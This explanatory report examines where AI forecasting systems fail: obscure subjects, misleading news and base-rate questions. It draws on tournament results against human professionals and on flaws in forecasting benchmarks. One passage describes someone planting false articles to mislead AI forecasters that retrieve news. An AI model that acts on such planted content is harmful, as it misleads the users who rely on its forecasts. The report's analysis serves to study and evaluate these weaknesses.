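# Where AI forecasters fail: obscure topics, misleading events and base rates

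## How AI forecasters work and how they are scored

An AI forecaster is a large language model combined with software that searches for information, gives it to the model and turns the model's answers into a probability for a future event. Most questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a politician will resign by the end of the month or whether a company will go bankrupt this year. Many come from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for such events, or from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on them. In live tournaments, the best systems now score close to professional human forecasters on average, but they may still fail when the subject is obscure, when someone is trying to mislead, or when the right answer depends on how often such events happen rather than on the news.

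Statistical forecasting, the older kind, extrapolates from tables of past figures. AI forecasters mostly do judgmental forecasting, in which someone reads reports, recalls similar cases and settles on a number. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, give the example of a property whose price a statistical model can estimate from similar properties. If a newspaper then reports that the foundations of a nearby building are shifting, any reader can tell that the price will probably fall, but the model's table has no column for that information. A language model can use the report, though its forecast then depends on the report being true.

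### From the question to a probability

The usual design for an AI forecaster comes from a system that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built around OpenAI's GPT-4 and described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). One of their test questions was whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost the post of Speaker, would resign from the US House of Representatives by 30 November 2023. The system receives such a question with a background paragraph, a set of dates and the resolution criteria, which are the rules that fix in advance what counts as Yes. For this question, a public announcement or credible reports of a resignation would count, even if McCarthy had not left his seat by the deadline.

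The language model first writes search queries. One prompt asks for them directly. Another has the model break the question into sub-questions and write queries for those, because a direct search tends to miss indirect evidence (for an election, it finds the polls but not the campaign finances). For McCarthy, the sub-questions might concern his fundraising or a special election in his district. Two news services then return up to ten English-language articles for each query, all published before the date of the forecast.

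A cheaper model reads the title and first 250 words of every article and rates its relevance to the question from 1 (irrelevant) to 6. Articles rated 3 or lower are discarded. The rating prompt covers only relevance and doesn't instruct the model to consider whether the article is true or who published it. The same model then summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words, and the forecasting model receives the fifteen most relevant summaries but not the articles themselves.

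The forecasting model writes out its reasoning in a fixed order. It restates the question, lists reasons for No and for Yes, rates their strength, weighs them up and gives a first probability. It then considers whether it was too confident or not confident enough, and whether it overlooked anything, such as the base rate (how often such events happen). The base rate therefore affects the forecast, if at all, only as a correction to a probability the model has already drawn from the news.

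On whether McCarthy would resign, a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues had trained further on good forecasts listed strong reasons for No (he had made no decision and announced nothing) and moderate ones for Yes (he had hinted that he wanted to leave). At the checking step, it described the base rate for such resignations as "not well-established" and went on to forecast 20%. The question resolved No. The model's articles ran up to and including 30 November, by which time the human forecasters had gone down to 1%.

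Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the software runs the model several times and combines the answers. Halawi and colleagues use six. Suppose the six are 5%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 50%. The 50% answer pulls the mean up to a little over 16%, while the median is 10%. Halawi and colleagues calculate what they call a trimmed mean, which halves the weight of the answer furthest from the median and spreads the removed weight over the others. Here it gives 13%. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, follow much the same steps with smaller models. They use five written queries plus the question itself, and take the median of five forecasts. Combining runs removes much of the random scatter but not the errors that all the runs share, and runs based on the same summaries may share quite a few.

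Newer systems let the model make more of the decisions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general scheme as a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as a search or a call to a calculator, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it commits to a probability. Alur and colleagues run several such agents side by side. A supervising model then compares the agents' reasoning and runs further searches where they disagree, often to look up a base rate or check a claim. Finally, a statistical correction called Platt scaling moves over-cautious probabilities away from 50%.

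### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, before considering the details of a particular case. To calculate one, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases treated as the same kind. The choice is rarely obvious. The model's remark about McCarthy has some merit, since he belonged to several classes at once.

With one month to go, two reasonable reference classes give very different base rates for whether McCarthy would leave the House. The departure rates here are invented for illustration. He was a member of the House, and if 12 of its 435 members resign in a two-year term, the rate is 2.8% over 24 months, or about 0.1% a month. He was also a Speaker who had lost the post. If half of all such Speakers leave the House within a year, at a steady pace, the chance in any one month is 1 − 0.5^(1/12), or about 5.6%, which is nearly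 fifty times higher. House members supply hundreds of cases, most of them quite unlike his, while the former Speakers resemble him but number only a handful.

How much this matters depends on what the news can add. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, describe a design that reverses the usual order: the system fixes a base probability first, from a quantitative model where one suits the question, and each further factor then multiplies the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so that 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The rule is

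$$\text{final odds} = \text{base odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots$$

where each LR, or likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing that piece of evidence if the answer is Yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is No. To get from the House members' 0.1% to the 20% that the model gave, the evidence would have to be more than 200 times as probable in a world where McCarthy was about to resign as in one where he was not. From the former Speakers' 5.6%, a factor of about 4 is enough. Hints in the press might be worth a factor of 4; it is hard to see how they could be worth 200.

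The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Five articles that repeat one rumour are one piece of evidence, so Cao and colleagues have their system merge or drop factors with a common cause. A model that weighs its summaries in prose has no such rule to prevent it from counting the same evidence more than once.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

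Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2$$

where p is the probability given to Yes and o is 1 if the answer turned out to be Yes and 0 if it was No. Lower is better, and a system's score is the mean over all its questions. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which takes the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

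$$-\ln p \ \text{ if Yes}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if No}$$

In this form, too, lower is better (some platforms reverse the sign).

| Probability given to Yes | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

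On the McCarthy question, the model's 20% forecast received a Brier score of 0.04 and the human crowd's 1% received 0.0001. That difference is small compared with the penalty for a confident mistake. The same model gave a 95% chance that the film *Barbie* would take at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on their opening weekend. Its summaries contained projections that *Barbie* would come out ahead, and the model treated these as results. The question resolved No, so the forecast scored 0.9025. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores infinity.

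Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting an honest estimate. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster answers p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The other term is the penalty for giving a probability p that differs from q, and it is zero only when p equals q.

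That penalty is very small for rare events, so a system could be badly wrong about how rare they are and lose almost nothing on the leaderboard. Answering 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the expected Brier score, although the answer is ten times too high. Under the logarithmic score, the same mistake adds about 0.007 on average. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores put too much weight on questions with a high base rate.

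### What a forecaster earns by knowing only the base rate

Suppose that a share b of the questions in a test resolve Yes, and that someone answers b to every one of them without reading it. On the questions that resolve Yes the error is 1 − b, on the others it is b, and the mean Brier score is

$$b(1-b)^2 + (1-b)b^2 = b(1-b)$$

Lu and Zhang's test set holds 500 questions, of which 15% resolved Yes. Always answering 15% on this set gives a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, while always answering 50% gives 0.25, as it does on any set of questions. Because always answering 15% requires no knowledge of the individual questions, a system must score below 0.1275 to show skill. A system that scored 0.18 would do better than always answering 50% but worse than always answering 15%.

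The benchmark depends on b, the share of questions that resolve Yes. It is 0.25 when half of them do, 0.1275 when 15% do, and 0.0475 when 5% do. A Brier score of 0.12 would be impressive in the first case, barely better than the benchmark in the second, and poor in the third, so raw scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly.

Nobody knows b until the questions have resolved, and a live forecaster has to estimate it from earlier ones, so the benchmark makes the base rate look slightly better than it would in practice. On the other hand, a narrower reference class makes the benchmark harder to beat, if the count behind it is sound. Among Lu and Zhang's questions, 12% of those from Polymarket resolved Yes, compared with 23% of those from Metaculus. Someone who knew only the rate for each of the four platforms in the set would score about 0.124.

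### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. You can check this by grouping its forecasts by stated probability and counting how many of the events in each group happened. The figures below are invented.

| Probability given | Questions | Resolved Yes | Share that resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
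| 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 70% | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% |

This forecaster is well calibrated at 10% and 30% but overconfident at higher probabilities. Events it gives a 90% chance happen only 72% of the time. If they happened 98% of the time, it would be underconfident, which is the fault that Platt scaling can correct.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 15% of the questions in a set resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 15% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible (close to 0 or 1, for a Yes-or-No question) as long as calibration holds. Errors can also cancel within a row of the table. The 200 questions at 10% might consist of 100 on well-known subjects, of which 2 resolved Yes, and 100 on obscure ones,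 of which 18 did. The row would show that 10% resolved Yes, matching the forecast, even though the forecasts were too high for the well-known subjects and too low for the obscure ones.

### Three conditions under which good forecasters may fail

A subject is obscure when the system can find few documents about it. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) generates some of its questions from databases. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will increase by at least 10% over the current month's value by a given date. A news search in English is unlikely to find much about that.

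In other cases, someone with a stake in the event or the forecast puts out false or slanted information. Lu and Zhang give the example of whether Tether, which issues a widely traded digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. A trader who had bet on Yes could plant news by publishing articles about missing reserves and waiting for a forecaster to retrieve them. Deception can also make insolvency look less likely, since any company in real trouble has reasons to hide it.

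The last condition is that the answer follows from the base rate while the news points elsewhere, or nowhere. Halawi and colleagues' collection includes the question whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023, with tests and accidents counting as Yes. Threats and weapons programmes make news every week, and a system that retrieves those stories has plenty to reason about. The number of recent years with a detonation is a better guide, and that number is low. (People find this hard too: the human forecasters stood near 30% at three points over the life of the question, which resolved No.)

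A question can meet more than one condition. The protests in Niger are an obscure subject, but the question is also a base-rate question, because past monthly counts are probably the best guide to the answer. Large financial firms seldom become insolvent in any given year, so planted articles about Tether pull a forecaster away from a useful base rate. A bad forecast on such a question does not by itself show which condition caused it. Testing that requires changing one condition while holding the others fixed, for example by adding false articles to a question and changing nothing else.

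A forecaster is brittle if it is accurate on average but makes large errors on a kind of question that can be identified in advance. Suppose a system has a mean Brier score of 0.10 on 950 questions and 0.50 on another 50. Its overall score is 0.12, so a leaderboard would rank it level with a system that scores 0.12 on every kind of question. Every forecaster has some bad misses, and anyone can group them together after the questions have resolved. Showing that a forecaster is brittle requires a description that picks out the bad questions beforehand, such as "few articles exist about it" or "someone gains if the forecast is wrong". Such a description could help a careful user set those questions aside, or help someone with money on the outcome find them.

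## Live tournaments against professional forecasters

The most direct comparison between AI forecasters and skilled people comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus began in 2024 under the name AI Benchmarking. The bots forecast events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data or in search results. Metaculus said in its report on the last quarter of 2024 that it also tries to avoid questions with a close counterpart on another forecasting site or in a financial market, because a bot could do well on those by copying.

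### How FutureEval compares bots with Pros

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed it after ninety minutes. Ten Pros, professional forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their track record and clear reasoning, answered 99 of the same questions, drawn largely at random. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots, which did not see the Pros' forecasts or discussions, answered in the last ninety minutes of the three days, so both sides could draw on the same news.

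The main result compares two teams of ten. To pick the bot team, Metaculus ranks all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not receive and takes the top ten, so a lucky run on the shared questions cannot earn a bot its place. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the question resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

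and if it resolves No, 1 − p replaces p in both places. Suppose the bots give 40% and the Pros 50% to an event that then happens. The score is 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A negative average means that the bots did worse than the Pros.

### Six seasons of scores

Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* (2024) put the bot team's average in the first season at −11.3. The gap narrowed a little in the next quarter and then widened. Wilson and Bash (2025) reported −17.7 in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, and Metaculus measured −20.03 a quarter later. The two seasons of 2026 look very different. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest score as −0.26.

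| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, between two equally good teams. (For Q2 2025 and spring 2026 Metaculus reported one-sided values, which the table doubles. The summer interval follows from the score and its p-value.)

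If a perfect forecaster correctly gives 50% to each of many questions and a rival answers either 21% or 79% at random, the rival's expected score is about −20.5, close to the bots' result in the second quarter of 2025. If the rival instead chooses at random between 42% and 58%, the expected score is about −1.3, close to the bots' result in spring 2026.

The improvement between those two seasons is too large to be luck, because the intervals are far apart. Its timing is less clear because the series has no score for autumn 2025. The apparent decline before it may not be real, since the first four intervals overlap and Metaculus notes that the true score could have been −15 throughout. The gap might also have widened in 2025 even though the bots were getting better, because Metaculus had added numeric and multiple-choice questions and the Pros had learned to work as a team. A simple bot that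 Metaculus ran on GPT-4o, with an almost unchanged prompt, fell from 4th place of 55 to 82nd of 96 over the four seasons, which suggests that the other bots were improving.

By spring 2026 the average gap had shrunk, and the two teams' forecasts must also have been much closer together on the typical question, because the 95% interval had narrowed from about 17 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 7 points on nearly the same number of questions. The summer interval is wider again, at about 12.5 points, so some of the larger disagreements may have returned.

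### Question types and the size of the misses

The bots' worst results in 2025 were on multiple-choice questions. The number of questions is in brackets.

| Question type | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (yes or no) | −9.8 (48) | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) |
| Multiple choice | −37.5 (24) | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) |
| Numeric | −8.7 (20) | −23.2 (21) | +3.47 (21) |

In spring 2026 the bots outscored the Pros on numeric questions for the first time, but Metaculus warns against giving these splits much credence because the samples are small. The multiple-choice figure is an average over nine questions. If the bots gave the winning option half the probability that the Pros did on one of them, that question would score −69 and lower the average by 7.7 points, which is more than the whole deficit.

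The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the shared questions that spring, but the two were nearly level on average because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A brittle forecaster should show the opposite pattern, with many narrow wins and a few disastrous losses, so the spring result is some evidence that the bot team was not brittle on questions of this kind.

Two features of the tournament design may hide bad misses, though. Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so the worst ones never count (the website also stops people from entering them). And taking the median of ten bots discards a wild answer from one or two of them, while a user who relies on a single bot would get that answer.

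Single bots did worse than small teams of bots. In spring 2026 the top-ranked bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team, while most teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually on the shared questions, Pros took nine of the top ten places. By summer they took six, and only four of the ten Pros beat every bot, according to Wilson. Adding more bots to a team stops helping beyond a certain point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, about where the best bots stood in 2024. The near-tie with the Pros therefore applies to the best bots, and someone who buys or builds an AI forecaster without a tournament record has no particular reason to expect the same result.

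### The largest disagreements

Averages can't show whether the remaining failures fall on obscure subjects, misleading events or base rates, but individual questions might. Metaculus published the ten most extreme questions for the last quarter of 2024. The bot "team" that quarter was a single bot, pgodzinai, which the software engineer Phil Godzin built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Metaculus does not sort its questions by these conditions, so the last column is a judgement based on each question's wording.

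| Question (December 2024 unless stated) | Bot | Pros | Outcome | Score | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami's lowest temperature never below Anchorage's highest | 12% | 86% | Yes | −196.9 | Base rate |
| Virginia Beach home prices up at least 4% in the year to November | 20% | 75% | Yes | −132.2 | Obscure |
| Trump's net favourability above −4 | 21% | 75% | Yes | −127.3 | Neither |
| Fewer than 275 whooping cough cases in New Zealand in two weeks | 23% | 78.5% | Yes | −122.7 | Obscure, base rate |
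| "Hazardous" air in New Delhi for a third of two weeks | 20% | 60% | Yes | −109.9 | Base rate |
| More than one US dairy recall | 20% | 62% | No | +74.4 | Obscure, base rate |
| An Andrea Bocelli concert in New York sells out | 36% | 75% | No | +94.0 | Obscure |
| Nvidia the world's most valuable company at year end | 3% | 72% | No | +124.3 | Neither |
| Another of Trump's cabinet picks drops out | 20% | 80% | No | +138.6 | Base rate |
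| At least 2 million Alabama residents in drought | 37% | 91% | No | +194.6 | Obscure |

Four of the bot's five worst results involve an obscure subject, a base-rate question or both, and so do four of its five best. None of the ten involves anyone trying to mislead a forecaster, so these results provide no evidence either way about deception.

On all ten questions, the bot gave a lower probability than the Pros. It lost the five that resolved Yes and won the five that resolved No. Godzin told the models in the prompt that they had been overconfident and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes, which may have pushed the forecasts down. All Metaculus questions are a very broad reference class for a question about the weather in Miami.

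Metaculus points out that if the bot's probabilities on its five worst questions had been right, all five would have resolved Yes less than one time in a thousand. This is less damning than it sounds, because the Pros' probabilities on the bot's five best questions imply that all five would resolve No only about one time in two thousand.

The previous season, in the third quarter of 2024, had the opposite pattern. On their five worst questions, the bots gave probabilities between 70% and 75%, the Pros gave much lower ones, and all five resolved No. Metaculus found that the bots generally leaned towards Yes. Events they gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. The bots also handled ranges inconsistently. The chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies exceeds $1.5 trillion must equal the chance that it exceeds $2 trillion plus the chance that it falls between the two amounts. On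 questions of this kind, the bots' probabilities for the parts added up to 1.24 times their probability for the whole on average, compared with 1.02 times for the Pros.

Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the FutureEval home page, lists three more bot wins. In one, the base rate was a poor guide to whether Chinese youth unemployment would exceed 18% in August 2024. The Pros gave this 6% because the rate usually falls after July. The bots gave it 62% because they thought July's sharp rise might continue, and it did. The base rate helped the bots on the next question, which was whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. He did not attend. The bots had given 20% because they found no report that he planned to go, while the Pros had given 78% because he had attended the previous two and was close to Trump.

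The remaining win shows that a good score on one question can mean little. Metaculus asked whether one of its own bots would finish in the top 100 of its Quarterly Cup, an open tournament in early 2025. The Pros looked up the bots' current places, 277th and 299th, and gave 0.7%. The bots could not find the rankings, reasoned that AI was improving, and gave 81%. One of Metaculus's bots did finish in the top 100. On the Nvidia question in the table, the bot gave 3% because it believed the company was worth $1.2 trillion when it was worth $3.6 trillion. Both forecasts count as large wins, even though the bots failed to retrieve a current figure that mattered a great deal to each question.

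Metaculus saw no systematic theme in the questions of late 2024, but thought that the Pros were generally better at finding information. Consistent with that view, the Pros' average forecast that season was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 26 points for the bot. Both were well calibrated, so the Pros' advantage lay in telling the two groups apart. The models behind these lists are about two years old, so the lists don't describe the best systems of 2026.

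Results by topic would test the effect of obscurity better than anyone's sorting of extreme cases, but the spring 2026 analysis splits the comparison with the Pros only by question type. Its questions spanned 17 subject categories, so a split by topic would leave fewer than six shared questions per category on average. The analysis doesn't split results by time to resolution either. Every question resolved between January and May, so the times would vary little, and the near-tie covers only forecasts made weeks or months ahead.

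Conditional forecasts estimate how probable one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Scott Alexander consulted for the article still expected them to trail top human forecasters. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi, a British start-up, is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions.

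### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

Evidence from outside FutureEval suggests similar skill. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, introduced by Karger and colleagues, and compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with that median. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means a difference too small to distinguish statistically.

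*The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, reports the p-values behind the announcement. FRI tested each leading system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is close to statistical significance. FRI noted that many of the intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity better than a clear AI lead.

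The significance of parity on ForecastBench for obscure subjects depends on the benchmark's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that some of its "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from a database and have little in common with the new geopolitical situations and thinly documented problems that decision-makers ask about. It also says nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or largely copy market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts to those decision-makers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difference. Its point about thin documentation still holds, because a strong average on questions with sports or climate records is little evidence of accuracy on subjects without such records.

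An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots, for the first time in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. On 20 August, about two weeks before the end, bots held first, fourth and fifth place, so the top rankings were still changing. De Neufville calls such performances "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head contests. FutureEval makes a stricter comparison by having fixed teams answer the same questions, and bots have not yet finished ahead there.

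### De Neufville, Metaculus and the start-ups

In February 2026 Metaculus's chief executive, Deger Turan, said that AI models were not yet better than the Pros but were improving fast enough that people should prepare for that to change. Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. It based that projection on a leaderboard where every model uses the same standard prompt, but the bot team consists of the best systems that anyone has entered. The summer result therefore does not strictly show that the projected date was too late. Metaculus has interests on both sides, since it offers its Pros' services to clients and also has its own AI forecasting tool, Autocast. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, says Autocast can be used on almost any question.

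The start-ups cite trading profits as evidence. FutureSearch, which came fifth in the September Cup, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market, according to Hindustan Times. One of the developers behind another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports hearing similar claims from founders at a conference. He believes them, though he allows that one founder's stock-market gains could be luck. FutureSearch had offered him a trial of its system so that he could write about it.

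Real profits are hard to fake, but they come from bets that the trader chose. FutureSearch bets where its system disagrees with the market, and it can skip any question on which it has too little information. A user who needs an answer to an obscure question can't skip it. People who tried something similar and lost also have less reason to talk about it at conferences, so it is hard to know how many there are. Some of the companies' methods address AI forecasters' weak points directly. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system specialist datasets from behind paywalls, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy to decide which to use.

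In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, argued that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He had come to believe that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that an AI system can do the analysis instead. He considers base rates a strength of AI forecasters, because they have time to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies. He also says they handle obscure sources well, citing Preseen's agent, which read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

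De Neufville has been working with Preseen, so he has a close view of these systems and a stake in their reputation. His two examples are also about finding and reading documents, and he gives no scores for the forecasts that followed. He acknowledges that agents sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters make. They also can't always read web pages that people can, particularly pages that rely on JavaScript. He expects the web page problem to be fairly easy to fix, but until then it could matter on questions like the one about Nvidia, where the forecast depends on a current figure that a person could look up in a minute.

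## What the tests leave out or cannot detect

A forecaster can score well on average and still fail on a particular kind of question if the test contains few questions of that kind. The test may also misrepresent how often events happen, reveal part of the answer, or be too small to detect the failure.

### How filters remove obscure subjects

Researchers often collect questions from prediction markets, discard most of them and test on the rest. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, began with about 10,000 questions from January to July 2025, taken from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. They removed the markets with little trading, then used a language model to sort the others into politics, entertainment, sports, technology, finance and geopolitics, and to mark anything else as irrelevant. This left about 700 questions. A second pass with a stricter prompt removed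 personal and "localized" questions, leaving 392, and the final test used 150 of these.

Many of the removals were right. One question was called "Daily coinflip". Every honest forecaster would answer 50%, so the question can't be used to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Another was about whether its own market price would close above 50%, and a third was about whether the person who posted it would receive 10,000 Mana. These questions are obscure in a sense, because no documents exist about such things, but users learn nothing useful from a forecaster's failure on them.

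A filter on trading volume can't separate private questions from public ones that few people care about. A council election in a small town and a stranger's next gym visit might attract five traders each. Paleka and colleagues found that more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved in each month they examined had fewer than 12 forecasters. They say that filtering by the number of forecasters removes many reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve quickly.

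Karkar and Chopra's second prompt looks better suited to this. It keeps anything about a public event that someone can verify, so it should keep the question about the council election and drop the one about the gym visit. But they applied it only to questions that had already passed the volume filter. Their six categories also have no obvious place for health or the weather, so the model might well have marked questions about whooping cough in New Zealand or drought in Alabama as irrelevant, though Metaculus asked about both in 2024. Some obscure questions did get through, such as whether a training programme called MATS would open applications in March.

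Other researchers set similar thresholds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses 568 Metaculus questions with at least 20 forecasters each. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses only Polymarket questions with at least $50,000 of trading, to exclude "low-liquidity noise". It also aims for roughly equal numbers of questions from each tenth of the price range, because most markets have prices near 0 or 1, where the systems it compares give almost identical forecasts. That is a sensible way to compare systems, but it means events priced below 0.1 make up only about a tenth of the test, so a system could badly overestimate the rarest of them with little effect on its average Brier score.

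ForecastBench does include obscure subjects, in a restricted form. Of 6,402 questions in a count reproduced by Paleka and colleagues, 3,220 come from ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. Many concern countries that English-language news rarely covers. The ACLED questions all follow one of two templates, asking whether the next monthly count will exceed the average over the past year or be more than about ten times that average. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that AI systems may have an advantage on questions like these, because they involve looking up data and establishing base rates. Good scores on them are therefore evidence that the systems can use a base rate when a table supplies it, but much weaker evidence of how well they would forecast events involving an obscure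 company or court case that has no such table.

### Questions written from news articles

Some researchers avoid the markets by having a language model write questions from news articles after the events. This supplies thousands of questions on many subjects, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the news favours things that happen. A newspaper is much more likely to report that schools in Nevada are closing this week than that schools in Washington are staying open.

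They give no figures for this example, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that in any week each US state has a 2% chance of closing its schools. Over a year the 50 states provide 2,600 cases, with 52 closures on average. Newspapers report every closure, but they mention schools staying open in only 1% of the other 2,548 cases, perhaps after a storm warning. A model that writes one question per article then produces 52 questions that resolve Yes and about 25 that resolve No. The share of Yes answers is 67%, although the true rate is 2%. In terms of odds,

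$$\text{odds in the test} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{share of closures reported}}{\text{share of non-closures reported}} = 0.0204 \times \frac{1}{0.01} \approx 2.04$$

The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two reporting rates, so collecting more articles doesn't reduce it. It also reverses the ranking of two simple forecasters:

| Answer to every question | Brier score on questions from the news | Brier score on all 2,600 cases |
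|---|---|---|
| 2% (the true base rate) | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Anyone who used the news questions to choose between these forecasters would pick the one that is useless in practice. A common fix is to alter some questions slightly so that they resolve the other way. If that lowers the share of Yes answers to 50%, the share is still 25 times the true rate.

A question's wording can also reveal its answer. Dai, Teehan and Ren's set of news questions includes one about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October. A forecaster who guesses that the question was written after the event answers Yes, while one who reasons from base rates answers close to 0% and is wrong. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they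 call the estimate subjective.

As a more objective check, they also trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the set, without giving it any articles. Its training data could not have covered the events it was tested on, yet it reached up to 80% accuracy in choosing between four options, where guessing gives 25%. The same method reached only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions. High scores on the news questions may therefore depend heavily on clues in the wording.

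When a model writes test questions from news articles, it can also miss companies that have closed. If a company closes early in 2025, few later articles mention it, so the model is unlikely to write a question about its third-quarter revenue. Someone could reasonably have asked that question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero. The test therefore leaves out one of the cases in which a forecaster that extrapolates from a company's past would be most wrong.

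Even a test with accurate base rates can rank the wrong forecaster higher, because the Brier score (where lower is better) puts little weight on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of Yes and 50 with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions, and scores 0.125 overall. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions. The second forecaster scores about 0.10 and ranks higher, despite being unable to tell which rare events will happen.

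### Market prices in the prompt

Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark supplies the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. If that price is 36%, a system can answer 36% without doing any research.

*The Copier Line*, an audit by a pseudonymous author who links to the code, works out how much credit this would earn. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If d is the average difference, with negative values better than the market, the published index is

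$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C + d}\right)$$

where C is the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The benchmark takes the market's score from the price on the due date. The price that forecasters see is ten days older and a little less accurate, so copying it gives d = 0.0076 and an index of 70.9.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
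| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
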